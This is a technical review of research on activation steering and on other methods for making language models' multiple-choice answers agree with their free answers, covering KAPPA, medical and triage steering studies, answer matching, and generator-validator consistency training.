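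The method also needs labelled questions from the dataset it will run on. It doesn't need many, since KAPPA still beat the unsteered model when Park and colleagues trained the probes on a tenth of the data, or about 220 prompts for TruthfulQA. But the probes rarely work on other datasets. The exceptions are mostly datasets that require skills similar to those in the training data. For example, probes trained on the BBH language tasks raised Llama's agreement on GSM8K by 4.8 points. Probes trained on GSM8K or the BBH language tasks did badly on the algorithmic tasks, producing few corrections and relatively many disruptions.

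Someone who has the labelled questions and needs only the answer letter could skip steering and use the probe's answer, which is usually more accurate. On TruthfulQA, this would give Qwen2.5 7B an accuracy of 80.1% instead of 64.1%. KAPPA is more interesting as a causal test, because it shows that changing the activations along the prediction probe's directions changes which option the model chooses.

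It is less clear what those directions represent. To check whether KAPPA simply raises the logit of the favoured letter, Park and colleagues measured the angle between the prediction probe's subspace and the output weights for the option symbols. At the layers they changed, the angle was about 65 to 70 degrees, and they conclude that KAPPA mainly acts on something more abstract than the letters.

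Gao and colleagues' results make this conclusion less secure. In their experiments, a component with 15.4% of a steering vector's squared length carried 96.3% of its effect on the letters. That corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees between the vector and the letter-sensitive directions, since cos² 67° is about 0.15. The two measurements are not identical, but a vector at an angle of 65 to 70 degrees can evidently still act almost entirely through the letters. The successful transfer from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age, which used different option symbols, is better evidence for Park and colleagues' view, as is any effect on answers that contain no letters.

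### Effects on free answers

Park and colleagues tested for such an effect in Qwen2.5 7B. They removed the options from the prompt and applied one-layer KAPPA at every generated token, using the probes trained on multiple-choice prompts. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The table gives the percentage correct in both formats.

| Benchmark | Free answer: no steering | Free answer: KAPPA | Option choice: no steering | Option choice: KAPPA |
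|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 41.7 | 44.2 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| BBQ-Age | 89.7 | 89.9 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| GSM8K | 91.6 | 90.7 | 47.8 | 49.6 |

The 2.5-point gain on TruthfulQA is about as large as the gain on option choices. But the benchmark has only 817 questions, so the gain amounts to about 20 answers at most, and the paper gives no margin of error. Running this test on Llama, whose choices respond much more strongly to KAPPA, would be more informative.

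The loss of 0.9 points on GSM8K is small for steering. When Raj applied his behaviour vectors to four models, GSM8K accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, even though he chose their strength to preserve performance on three other benchmarks. The drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings, partly because he used just 64 problems.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered free-form answers with a fixed vector aimed at correctness. They trained a linear probe on 200 TruthfulQA questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the activations at the end of each answer. They then added the probe's direction to the residual stream at one layer, at strengths from −5 to +5, while the model answered the other 617 questions. At either extreme, the added vector was about a quarter as long as a typical activation.

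In Qwen2 7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 52% at +5 and 61% at −5. The paper's main figure, 9.1 points, is the difference between +5 and −5, and more than half of it comes from the higher error rate at −5. The improvement over no steering is about 4 points, which would be only about 1.4 standard errors if the steered and unsteered answers were independent samples. Comparing them question by question would be a more sensitive test.

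The table shows the swing in percentage points for all six models. A positive number means errors were less common at +5 than at −5. The controls are a random direction and one perpendicular to the probe's.

| Model | Error rate without steering | Probe's direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 72 | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
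| Qwen2 7B | 56 | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59 | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The probe's direction works better than both controls in every model. In Gemma, however, the controls changed the error rate more than the probe's direction did, but in the opposite way, so a change of 2.8 points there could easily be noise. The Qwen2 results are much more convincing.

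The marking is a bigger weakness. A program counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the benchmark's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. Steering could therefore lower the error rate by making the model use more words typical of correct answers, without making its claims more accurate. Cho and colleagues also had Qwen2 7B judge 300 of its own free answers, and its judgements often differed from the word-count results.

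Their probe is also worse at detecting correct answers when the model produces the answer itself. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, its AUC was 0.957 for answers the researchers supplied and 0.688 for letters Qwen2 7B generated. A direction that separates correct from incorrect answers when they are supplied may be much less useful while the model is still forming its answer.

### The comparison that is still missing

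None of these studies compares a model's free answer to each factual question with its option choice before and after steering, and totals can't replace this comparison. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B's totals are consistent with mismatches on anywhere from 0 to 41% of questions before steering. For its unsteered free answers and its choices under one-layer KAPPA, the range is 0 to 39%, so steering could have removed many mismatches or none.

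The experiment would be simple to run:

1. Collect free answers and option choices without steering, repeating each to measure noise.
2. Steer only the multiple-choice prompts.
3. Count the corrections among the mismatches and the disruptions among the questions that were right in both formats.
4. Steer the free prompts separately and check whether those answers change too.

The last step matters because steering can also make the two formats agree by making the free answer worse. If a model correctly writes Canberra but picks Sydney, steering can remove the mismatch by making it pick Canberra, or by making it write Sydney, which leaves both answers wrong.

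Researchers could also use KAPPA to target this kind of consistency directly, by training the knowledge probe to predict which option matches the model's own free answer instead of the option in an answer key. This would need no human labels and would test whether the answer the model would write is already readable when it picks a letter. However, the probe would also learn any mistakes in the free answers. On GSM8K, the method would probably achieve little without written working.

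## Where steering fails to correct the answer

KAPPA clearly improved Llama 3.1 8B's choices on TruthfulQA. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), Liu tried 29 versions of steering with fixed vectors on the same model, and none reliably improved its answers to medical exam questions. Steering worked slightly better in a study of clinical triage from the same year, but most errors remained.

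### Medical exam questions

Liu used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with lettered options, and let Llama reason for up to 600 tokens before choosing. The model answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". The label also required more than 200 tokens, but over 99% of wrong responses were that long. The label therefore marks errors on questions the model usually gets right, whether or not it thought for too long. There are no free answers to compare these errors with, so they are not strictly mismatches, but the model can clearly reach the right answer.

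A linear probe on the last token of finished responses distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other" would score 66.7%, so the signal is weak. The probe detected only 34% of the overthinking errors. Its balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, was 62.3%, although the abstract mistakenly reports 71.6% as the balanced accuracy. A second probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct responses, reached 81.5%.

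Liu argues that the signal develops while the model writes, because a probe at the end of the prompt scored only 54.4%. But that figure is a balanced accuracy, so it should be compared with 62.3%, which makes the increase 8 points instead of 17.

Liu built each steering vector by subtracting the average activation for one type of error from the average for correct responses. The error types were overthinking, factual errors, and faulty reasoning from correct facts. Other versions used the probes' weights, vectors from the end of the prompt, several layers at once, or combinations of directions. The table shows some of the results on 1,273 test questions. The first column of figures is in percentage points, and the other two give percentages of the initially wrong and initially right answers.

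| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for the detected type of error | −0.2 | 32.0 | 17.4 |
| The same, with vectors from the end of the prompt | +1.6 | 34.7 | 16.4 |
| Vectors at five layers | −1.6 | 35.5 | 22.2 |
| Overthinking probe, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 36.0 | 15.8 |
| Overthinking probe, strength 3 | −3.8 | 33.7 | 22.4 |
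| One vector shared by all errors | −12.1 | 28.2 | 33.7 |
| Overthinking direction erased | −3.6 | 31.3 | 20.7 |

None of the 29 steering configurations raised accuracy significantly. Seven lowered it significantly, at least before any correction for multiple tests, although Liu summarises all 29 as having roughly no effect. The other 22 changed accuracy by −2.6 to +1.8 points.

The first row of the table corresponds to about 142 corrections and 144 disruptions, which nearly cancel out. Steering may not have caused all of these changes, because Llama's unsteered accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Liu does not report how many answers change between unsteered runs.

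The study also can't rule out a small benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu calculates that a true gain of 2.5 points would almost never leave all 29 results near zero. But this calculation treats the tests as independent, when they share the same questions and use closely related vectors. Similar results elsewhere are more persuasive. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5 7B changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the vectors for each type of error made no net difference to Llama's accuracy, and the shared vector lowered it by 7 points.

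### The entanglement account

Liu attributes the failure of steering to an overlap between the direction that marks an overthinking error and the directions the model needs to answer. A probe can still read the error signal despite this overlap, but pushing the activations along that direction also disturbs the other computations that use it.

To measure the overlap, Liu averages the vectors for the three types of error into one shared direction s of length 1. The specificity of a vector v is the share of its squared length that is perpendicular to s:

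specificity = ‖v − (v·s)s‖² / ‖v‖²

The score is the fraction of a vector's squared length that is perpendicular to the shared direction s. The overthinking vector scores 0.119, so 88% of its squared length lies along s. A vector for refusing requests scores 0.999, so almost none of its squared length lies along s.

Erasing the overthinking direction means replacing each activation h with h − (h·d)d, where d is the direction scaled to length 1. This lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, correcting 131 answers and disrupting 177. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing ten random directions changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points, and the worst of them lowered it by 2.0. These results are causal evidence that something along the overthinking direction matters for answering. Liu acknowledges that it might simply be a necessary part of correct reasoning, with no separate error signal mixed into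 it.

The 12.1-point loss is harder to interpret. The shared vector points from wrong responses towards correct ones, so adding it should have raised accuracy if it captured correctness. Liu also found that steering shifted answers towards a single option, which made up 33 to 52% of them. A push towards one letter would lower accuracy even if the medical reasoning stayed intact. Liu took the vectors from the end of finished responses, where the model had already named a letter, so they may encode letters in the way Gao and colleagues observed.

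The contrast with refusal is also weaker than the two scores suggest, because the overthinking vector helped define the shared direction and the refusal vector did not. With 4,096 dimensions, almost any unrelated vector, even a random one, would score close to 1. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's specificity fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335.

Steering also had only a weak effect on refusal. Llama refused 4 of 50 borderline requests without steering and 9 at the best setting, which is enough to show that the software worked. Steering towards compliance made no clear difference. But Liu steered refusal in later layers and at higher strengths than most of the medical tests used, so the refusal and medical tests differed in more than specificity. Goel and colleagues' refusal steering worked much better in Haiku, but the prompt had already activated the feature.

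Liu also borrows a test from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which found that simple steering vectors work better when the concept lines up with the model's output vocabulary. The tokens most aligned with the overthinking direction were unrelated words and fragments such as "Knight" and "Engel", which fits with the failure to steer. Liu's numerical version of the test is less useful because it compares accuracies on two different tasks, 58.6% for separating overthinking from other errors and 81.5% for separating it from correct responses.

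### Clinical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. The models replied in free text, and a program searched the replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". The study therefore tests whether steering can correct free-text answers, not option choices.

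Qwen2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 benign messages. A linear probe on its activations separated hazards from benign messages with an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.982. The researchers then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed hazards:

| Intervention | Model | Misses corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
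| Hazard concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Control: random concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Detection vector at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Detection vector at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Control: random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

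Steerling-8B has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can set by hand. In the physician-written cases, the only ones covered here, the best setting for hazard concepts was off, but switching off random concepts corrected more misses. Basu and colleagues conclude that any disturbance of this layer would have had a similar effect.

Basu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into features, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set each of the top 20 to its average level in correctly detected cases. No responses changed, even when they doubled that level or used random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A fault in the intervention is also possible, because an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, and passing them through it would normally alter at least a few responses.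 The study had no test like Liu's refusal control to rule this out.

The remaining two methods, called activation patching and truthfulness separator vector steering, are almost the same. Both add the average difference between detected and missed hazards, at neighbouring layers. At strength 1, neither produced a net gain. The vector at layer 23 corrected 5 misses and disrupted 5 detections, while a random direction corrected 7 and disrupted 7.

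Stronger steering helped more. At strength 5, the vector at layer 23 gained a net 10 detections, and the random direction lost 6. Strength 10 gave the study's best result, but it has no random control because the researchers reached their four-hour computing limit. The vector probably beats a random direction there too, but by an unknown amount.

At best, steering raised the number of detected hazards only from 65 to 80 of 144, and even this gain may be overstated. The researchers built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they do not report what steering did to the benign messages. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care more readily would correct misses but also cause false alarms.

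### What the triage gap measures

Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's detection rate of 45.1% from the probe's AUC of 98.2% and call the result a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. But the two numbers measure different things. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, whereas the detection rate is the share of hazards flagged at one threshold and ignores false alarms.

The probe classified 96.3% of the messages correctly, compared with 70.3% for Qwen.

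Some of that gap comes from the scoring program. It searched for advice addressed to the patient, but Qwen often wrote phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list of phrases, the number of detected hazards rose from 65 to 105. At least 40 of the 79 misses were therefore hazards that Qwen had flagged in different words. Basu and colleagues argue that this undercount doesn't bias the steering results, because the same program scored both conditions. But they also built the detection vector from these labels, so it may partly encode a way of phrasing advice. Some of the 19 corrections could then be changes in wording.

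The two halves of the dataset raise another problem. Physicians wrote 200 of the messages, and the other 200 are real messages from Medicaid patients:

| Source | Hazards | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by physicians | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe that distinguished only which half a message came from, and flagged every physician-written message as a hazard, would flag 92% of the hazards and 27% of the benign messages. Without any medical information, it would have an AUC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.27)/2, or about 0.83, and an accuracy of 80%, higher than Qwen's.

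The actual probe does better than this, so it must detect more than the source. An AUC of 0.982 means that the probe puts about 2% of pairs of a hazard and a benign message in the wrong order. Even if all of those misordered pairs came from the physician-written half, the AUC within that half would be about 0.92. The real messages contain so few hazards that the AUC among them could be as low as 0.7 without contradicting the overall figure. Basu and colleagues do not report the two halves separately.

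The probe also reached an AUC of 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing. It averages over all the words in a message, and mentions of certain drugs or symptoms may be nearly enough to identify a hazard in this dataset. The high AUC may therefore show only that the text contains these clues, not that Qwen recognised the danger and failed to act on it. A probe trained on word counts would be a useful comparison.

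### When only the label changes

Steering can also separate an answer's content from its label. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B write multiple-choice questions and mark the correct option. For 200 questions where the model had marked A, they steered it towards B while it wrote the question.

In one case, the steered model wrote the same question and options as before, about the heat involved when a substance melts, but changed the marked answer from "heat of fusion" to "latent heat". Tang and colleagues class this as a change from a right label to a wrong one, though the example is imperfect because the heat of fusion is a kind of latent heat.

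At the highest strength, the correct answer moved from A to B in 22.2% of cases, compared with 8 to 10% for random vectors of the same length. Not all of these are label flips, because the model sometimes reordered the options so that B really was correct and sometimes wrote a different question. In another failure, it kept a question about the world's largest island but listed four oceans as options. Tang and colleagues do not count how often each happened.

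The steering was meant to change the position of the answer, not to correct it, but the results are still a reason to check the answer's content after steering. A vector that favours B would correct every mismatch in which B was the right option and another letter had scored slightly higher, without improving the link between the model's knowledge and its choices.

### Differences between models

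Results from one or two models are a poor guide to others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods was DoLa, which Park and colleagues had also tried. The researchers scored ten models on TruthfulQA by whether they assigned the highest probability to the single correct option. They chose DoLa's settings to maximise this score, but only two models improved. The original Llama 7B rose from 26% to 32% and Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. Five stayed the same and three got worse, including Qwen2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa's inventors had reported results only for the original Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tend to rise at the same layer, so DoLa has little to gain from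 comparing that layer with earlier ones.

The other two methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. One of these, the function vector, combines the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples. The tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. With default settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples gave in only 20% of combinations of model and task. A search over layers, heads and strengths raised this to 52%, but that figure is optimistic because it uses the best setting found for each combination.

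These tasks require a written word, and the study did not test CAA. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used CAA to make models refuse or point out conflicts when retrieved documents didn't support an answer. The gains again depended on the model, though the test had only 80 examples.

### What may separate failures from successes

KAPPA's gains and Liu's null result both involve Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't explain the contrast. The experiments differ in several other ways, and researchers have tested only some of them.

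One difference is that KAPPA's knowledge probe picks out an option, while Liu's vectors only separate correct responses from incorrect ones. Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one when there are several alternatives. In the triage task, every missed hazard needs the same change, from "no hazard" to "hazard", which may be why a fixed vector had some success there. Nobody has tested this explanation on Liu's questions, which would require training a knowledge probe on MedQA. Such a probe might not help much, since Park and colleagues' probes were barely more accurate than the models on other factual exams.

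The difference between fixed and input-specific changes has the most direct evidence, but the results are mixed. With one layer changed, KAPPA beat CAA in Llama but not in the Qwen models.

Liu also trained a small nonlinear network to calculate a separate change for each activation. It raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 answers and disrupting 104 (p = 0.025). This is the only significant improvement from changing activations in Liu's study, but the gain is smaller than the range in accuracy across unsteered runs and needs replication. Steering only when a probe predicted a likely error did not help significantly in any of four versions. The probe was trained on finished responses, and in the basic version it classified 93% of the tokens in unfinished responses as heading for an error.

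Two papers suggest why a fixed vector might fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that CAA works better when the activation differences for individual training examples point in similar directions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* attributes the failures to such vectors tending to strengthen whichever answer the model already prefers. Its evidence comes from probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers to identify which one the model gave a higher probability. These probes could still pick out correct answers to new questions.

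If that account applies to long responses, the answers to Liu's overthinking questions should be easy to correct, because the right answer usually has most of the probability. Answers to the other questions should get worse. Liu reports only the combined result, so readers cannot tell whether opposite effects cancelled out.

Varying the strength of a steering vector may also help. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that adapting the strength worked better than keeping it constant when they steered a model into another language. They did not test this on answer choices.

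KAPPA steered the model just as it was about to output an option, whereas Liu's vectors had to influence hundreds of tokens of reasoning. Neither Liu nor Basu and colleagues tested the same vector with and without written reasoning, so the effect of reasoning is unknown. In Liu's timing test, steering only the first half of a response lowered the score by 11 points, while steering only the second half lowered it by 7, the same as steering throughout.

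*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined agents that reason before they act. Adding a vector for a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector did. Replacing the entire activations at 12 token positions with those from another run produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases. Adding a single direction may therefore be too small a change once the model has written its reasoning. But reasoning doesn't always block steering. Cox and colleagues flipped more than half of the correct answers in models that reasoned first, though they steered towards wrong answers on yes/no questions, which is probably easier than correcting a choice among several options.

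Among these studies, only Liu's comparison of overthinking with refusal tests whether steering is more likely to succeed with a specific direction than with a shared one. It covers just two directions, which also differ in layer, strength and task, so it suggests that specificity predicts success but can't establish it.

Steering can also work with vectors other than the intended one. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used function vectors to make a Qwen model put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model translate into Spanish. Llama responded mainly to the right vector, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and vectors of natural size did very little.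 These results make the missing control in the triage study more important, because that study's best result also came from strong steering of a Qwen model. A random direction might not be a strict enough control there.

Shih and colleagues also steered a model with clear success. They trained it to write down the state of a puzzle after every move, then edited the activations at one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model's next step followed the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. The model had learned to use that value in its next calculation. Neither medical study shows that its probe reads a value the model uses in this way.

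## Remedies that leave the activations alone

Steering requires access to a model's activations and usually labelled questions, and simpler changes can help far more than steering does. On GSM8K, KAPPA hardly improved Qwen2.5 7B's option choices, while letting the model write a free answer nearly doubled its score. The main alternatives to steering are to collect the free answer first, to have the model review its choice, or to train it to be more consistent.

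### Answering before seeing the options

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* scores models on questions shown without their options, so a model can't pick the wrong option. The model writes a free answer, and a second model compares it with a reference answer. The second model therefore doesn't have to solve the question itself. The free answer must cover everything in the reference but may be more specific ("Labrador" for "dog"), and a number must be within 1% of the reference.

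The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose free answers a program can check by fixed rules. They measured how well each scoring method agreed with the program, using Scott's π:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of problems that the two methods mark alike and Pₑ is the share they would mark alike by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1.

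| Scoring method | π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 compares the free answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the free answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B picks from the full list | 0.26 |
| The option text with the highest probability counts as the choice | 0.07 |

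Even a very small model can do the comparison well. Option choices agree poorly with free answers mainly because choosing from a list overstates how often the model is right. In 85% of the disagreements, the option choice was right and the free answer was wrong.

With about 52% of free answers correct, a π of 0.26 and an 85% share imply that roughly 29% of all problems were reverse mismatches and about 5% were mismatches, which would make the mismatch rate about 10%. Judging each option separately gave a total score of about 50%, close to the free-answer score, but a π of 0.43 means that the two methods disagreed on more than a quarter of the problems.

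Rules can't mark most answers written in ordinary language, so the researchers also marked answers by hand for 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. When recent models marked the answers, their marks matched the human markers' about as well as the human markers' matched each other. Without the options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only 60%.

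Some of that fall comes from losing the clues in the options. After being fine-tuned to answer without seeing the question, Qwen3 4B picked the right option on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, where chance is 10%, and on 83% of questions in a two-option version of TruthfulQA.

Comparing answers adds little to the cost. Models wrote longer responses when shown the options, often because they solved the problem first and then started again if their answer was not among the options. For 17 models, the whole procedure cost about the same as a multiple-choice test or less.

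The larger drawback is the loss of usable questions. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, or have several correct answers. Removing these questions cut the data by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. The comparison also accepts answers that include extra possibilities, and the researchers did not test whether a model could pass by giving several answers at once.

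Answer matching changes a model's score without changing which option it chooses. To get a choice from the model's free answer, one would have to match that answer to the listed options. On the MATH problems, this would correct the 5% that were mismatches but could lose many of the 29% that were reverse mismatches, which were right only as option choices. Answering first therefore raises accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it loses. Raman and colleagues' largest models also did better when they could see the options while reasoning.

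Sometimes no option fits the free answer. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K without the options and 2.88 with them. It didn't find 2.88 among the ten options and picked the nearest one, 3.2, even though the missing value was a sign that it had overlooked the word "total".

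A matching procedure therefore needs a rule for when no option matches. It could return no answer, or let the model try again with the options visible, which might recover some of the reverse mismatches. If the list includes "Something else", a program could select that. This would have corrected most of the errors that GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B made in the mathematics test where the correct number was missing, because their working was usually right.

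### Reviewing an answer

Another simple remedy is to ask the model to check its answer. Rahmani and colleagues compared how this works with and without answer options. Six models, from SmolLM2 1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions about ambiguous pronouns and a small selection from TruthfulQA in both formats. The models then reviewed their answers up to five times, with their earlier answers still in the prompt.

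Models changed their free answers often. In the first one or two rounds, many changes corrected errors, but in later rounds models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. They changed their option choices much less, usually keeping both right and wrong ones. In both formats, accuracy mostly levelled off after the first round or two.

This is discouraging for mismatches, because the model must abandon a wrong option to correct one. But the study does not show how often the model had also given the right free answer, and review might work better in those cases.

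Rahmani and colleagues attribute the persistent choices to "logit inertia", meaning that the right option starts with too little probability for the model's later reasoning to get it chosen. They infer this from the answers, without tracking the logits. The earlier answers in the prompt might also make the model more likely to repeat itself. Asking for a review in a fresh prompt, without showing which option the model had picked, would help separate the two explanations.

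A model can also write several answers and choose the best. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this with 14 models on mathematics, factual questions and instruction following. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then picked one from a numbered list of them. The researchers compared the quality of the chosen answer with that of a random answer from the list, which is equivalent to the model's ordinary performance.

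Choosing rarely helped, with no significant gain in 54 of 56 comparisons by the paper's count. The two exceptions were on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where Llama 2 70B's score rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67.1% to 69.2%. On the same questions, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. A random pick would have kept it at 37.1%, so guessing can't explain the fall. The scoring may have contributed, since a reply that named no valid number received the score of the worst answer on the list.

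These results don't show that choosing is useless. It can help only when the list contains both right and wrong answers, so GPT-4 Turbo, which already scored 93.6% on GSM8K, had little room to improve. The strongest models usually improved slightly, but not significantly, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

The wrong answers offered also affect how well models choose. Models did much better when Jiang and colleagues replaced them with answers to other questions. A model's own errors tend to be plausible to that model, which makes them difficult distractors. This may partly explain why the reasoning models in *Chronologic* did so much better at rejecting their own errors, since the list always included the true answer.

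Choosing from a numbered list is also an option choice, so a model that has trouble linking an answer to its label may make the same mistake again with this remedy.

### Training a model to accept what it writes

Researchers can also train a model for generator-validator consistency. The *generator* is the model when it writes an answer, and the *validator* is the same model when it judges one. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but called "7 + 8 = 15" false.

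Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. A validator that called everything correct would always agree with the generator, so they randomized the tasks. In some tasks, they asked the generator at random for either a right or a wrong answer, and the validator had to tell which it was. In others, the validator chose between two texts in random order.

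GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, GPT-3.5 79% and the open model Alpaca 30B 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Scores varied widely between tasks, with GPT-4 at 52% on a task about conflicting instructions but 95% on factual questions. For each factual question, it wrote one correct and one misleading answer, then had to identify the correct one as A or B. That task is the closest to option choice, so GPT-4's overall score of 76% does not imply a 24% mismatch rate for option choice.

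To improve consistency, Li and colleagues collected pairs of written answers and verdicts, kept the pairs in which the two agreed, and fine-tuned the model on both parts. They then repeated the process with the fine-tuned model, and needed no answer key. Alpaca's consistency rose from 60% to 93% across six tasks. The paper also reports that the quality of the model's written answers improved by 16% and the accuracy of its verdicts by 6.3%.

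Filtering can improve accuracy without an answer key if the model makes different errors when writing answers than when judging them. In an invented example, a model writes the right answer 70% of the time and judges both right and wrong answers correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the filter keeps 56 right ones (0.7 × 0.8) and 6 wrong ones (0.3 × 0.2), so 90% of the training answers are right. If the model instead accepts 60% of its wrong answers, the filter keeps 18 of them, and only 76% of the training answers are right. Filtering helps less when the generator and validator share more errors.

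### Correcting for how common a phrase is

The 2023 measure covers only the answers a model writes, but a model may also have to judge answers it would rarely write, such as the options on a list. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the generator and validator across many candidate answers. For each candidate, they calculated the log-odds that the model would write the candidate's first token and the log-odds that it would say "Yes" when asked whether the candidate was correct. They then measured the correlation between the two.

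The two scores can differ in either direction. Gemma 2 2B answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but was unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". It was very likely to complete "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

RankAlign trains the validator to rank candidates in the same order as the generator. For a pair of candidates, w and l, where the generator gives w the higher probability, training minimises

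−log σ(β[log P(Yes | w) − log P(Yes | l)])

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss is small when the validator is more likely to say "Yes" to w. On average, the correlation rose by 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect.

But a generator's probabilities also depend on how common a phrase is. A model asked to name a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart should write "heart attack" more often than "myocardial infarction", although a good validator should accept both. A validator trained to copy the generator's ranking could learn to score correct but unusual phrases too low.

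Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, propose a correction for this, which they call FLORA. It starts from an idealised model that writes only what it believes when asked for a right answer, and only what it disbelieves when asked for a wrong one. Let V be the probability that this model gives to a candidate being correct. The probabilities of writing the candidate are then

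- when asked for a right answer: G = V × f
- when asked for a wrong answer: G′ = (1 − V) × f′

where f and f′ are how often the model would use that phrase, given that it believes or disbelieves it. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

G / G′ = V / (1 − V) × f / f′

If the phrase is equally common in both situations, f / f′ is one and only the validator's odds remain. FLORA therefore uses log G − log G′ as the generator's score. PriDe similarly divides out a model's preference for a letter. The invented numbers below show the effect on the heart question.

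| Candidate | G | G′ | G / G′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 60% | 0.6% | 100 |
| Myocardial infarction | 2% | 0.02% | 100 |
| Indigestion | 4% | 8% | 0.5 |

The raw probabilities rank indigestion above myocardial infarction, while the corrected scores rank the two right answers equally and well above indigestion. In practice, f and f′ may differ, and nobody can measure them directly. Models may also be bad at producing wrong answers on request. A version of FLORA that uses less compute avoids asking for wrong answers and instead subtracts the log-probability of the phrase without any question.

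The correction that takes less compute makes a large difference even without training. On instruction-following tasks, Gemma 2 9B's generator score separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 57.5 out of 100, while the corrected score reached 81.0. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from comparing the wrong quantities.

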